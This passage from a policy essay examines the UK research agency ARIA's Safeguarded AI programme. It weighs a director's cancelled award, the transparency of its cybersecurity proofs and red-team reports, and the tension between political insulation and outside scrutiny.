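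Outsiders can check half of Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the award. METR's figures support his claim about the pace of AI progress, but the evidence on how much a dedicated team could still have added is in the applicants' unpublished forecasts.

The published facts also fit a less flattering explanation, that there were no good proposals. Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have chosen nobody, and he may have known something about the quality of the funded teams' plans, because he had been able to discuss them with the teams over the summer. Later progress in automated proof supports the reason he gave, that AI progress had made good proposals unnecessary, but a competition that failed because the applicants were weak would have ended the same way.

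ARIA could have settled this with a page written at the time, giving the number of teams likely to apply, the value Dalrymple placed on the award when the competition opened and when he cancelled it, and what would have persuaded him to continue. None of that requires naming an applicant. Without such a record, an outsider can conclude that the change of course was reasonable, but not that it was the best choice available.

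The cybersecurity projects should be easier to judge. Their proofs have to be public, so any expert can rerun the checks and look for gaps in what the teams chose to prove. Outsiders will also need the red team's reports, because without them they can't tell a component that survived a week of skilled attack from one that nobody attacked seriously.

### The case for insulation and the case for scrutiny

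Dominic Cummings, the former prime ministerial adviser who pressed for the agency, wanted a small number of people to be responsible for it, outside ministerial oversight. Tooze, a policy officer at the Campaign for Science and Engineering, reported that Cummings saw little point in creating it unless it worked in a decisively different way from UKRI. Safeguarded AI shows why this freedom is valuable. If AI models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by about two-thirds during a three-month review, so a new plan's forecasts would be out of date by the time officials had approved it.

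Political insulation also protects ideas that most experts doubt. A minister who had to approve Safeguarded AI in 2024 could have found well-qualified people who called it infeasible, and refusing would have been the safe choice. Yet the programme's bet that untrusted AI could produce proofs now looks good. ARIA's £50 million geoengineering programme would be even easier to attack. Directors who expect a hostile hearing for every cancellation will also tend to let bad projects finish, because a disappointing final report attracts less attention.

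The same freedom is also a reason for scrutiny, because the director who writes the plan also judges whether it is working. Someone who has believed in an idea for five years may be the last to see that it has failed, and colleagues hired to carry it out are badly placed to say so. Researchers with a different idea also had few other sources of public money in Britain at the time, so they can fairly ask why Safeguarded AI deserved the funding.

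The row over the chair is good evidence that outside scrutiny can change decisions. Officials had examined Clifford's position in private and accepted it with safeguards, but the arrangement lasted only four days after the public learned of it. Scrutiny can also improve later bets. If ARIA published its failed forecasts along with its successful ones, the next director and other funders could learn from them.

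These arguments conflict most over approval in advance, which takes time and gives cautious people a veto, and much less over explanations afterwards. ARIA could still cancel an award in an afternoon even if it had to publish a dated account of its reasons within a month or two, and it could withhold anything that would expose an applicant's ideas. Directors might write defensively, and a staff of 86 would have more paperwork, but these drawbacks seem modest for decisions worth many millions of pounds.

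The government was due to update its framework for ARIA by January 2026, but in June the web page for DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) still gave April 2023 as the date of the last change. Responsibility for ARIA has since passed from DSIT to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The first formal review of ARIA's performance is due in 2032, more than four years after Safeguarded AI ends, and the department can hold an earlier one only if ARIA agrees.
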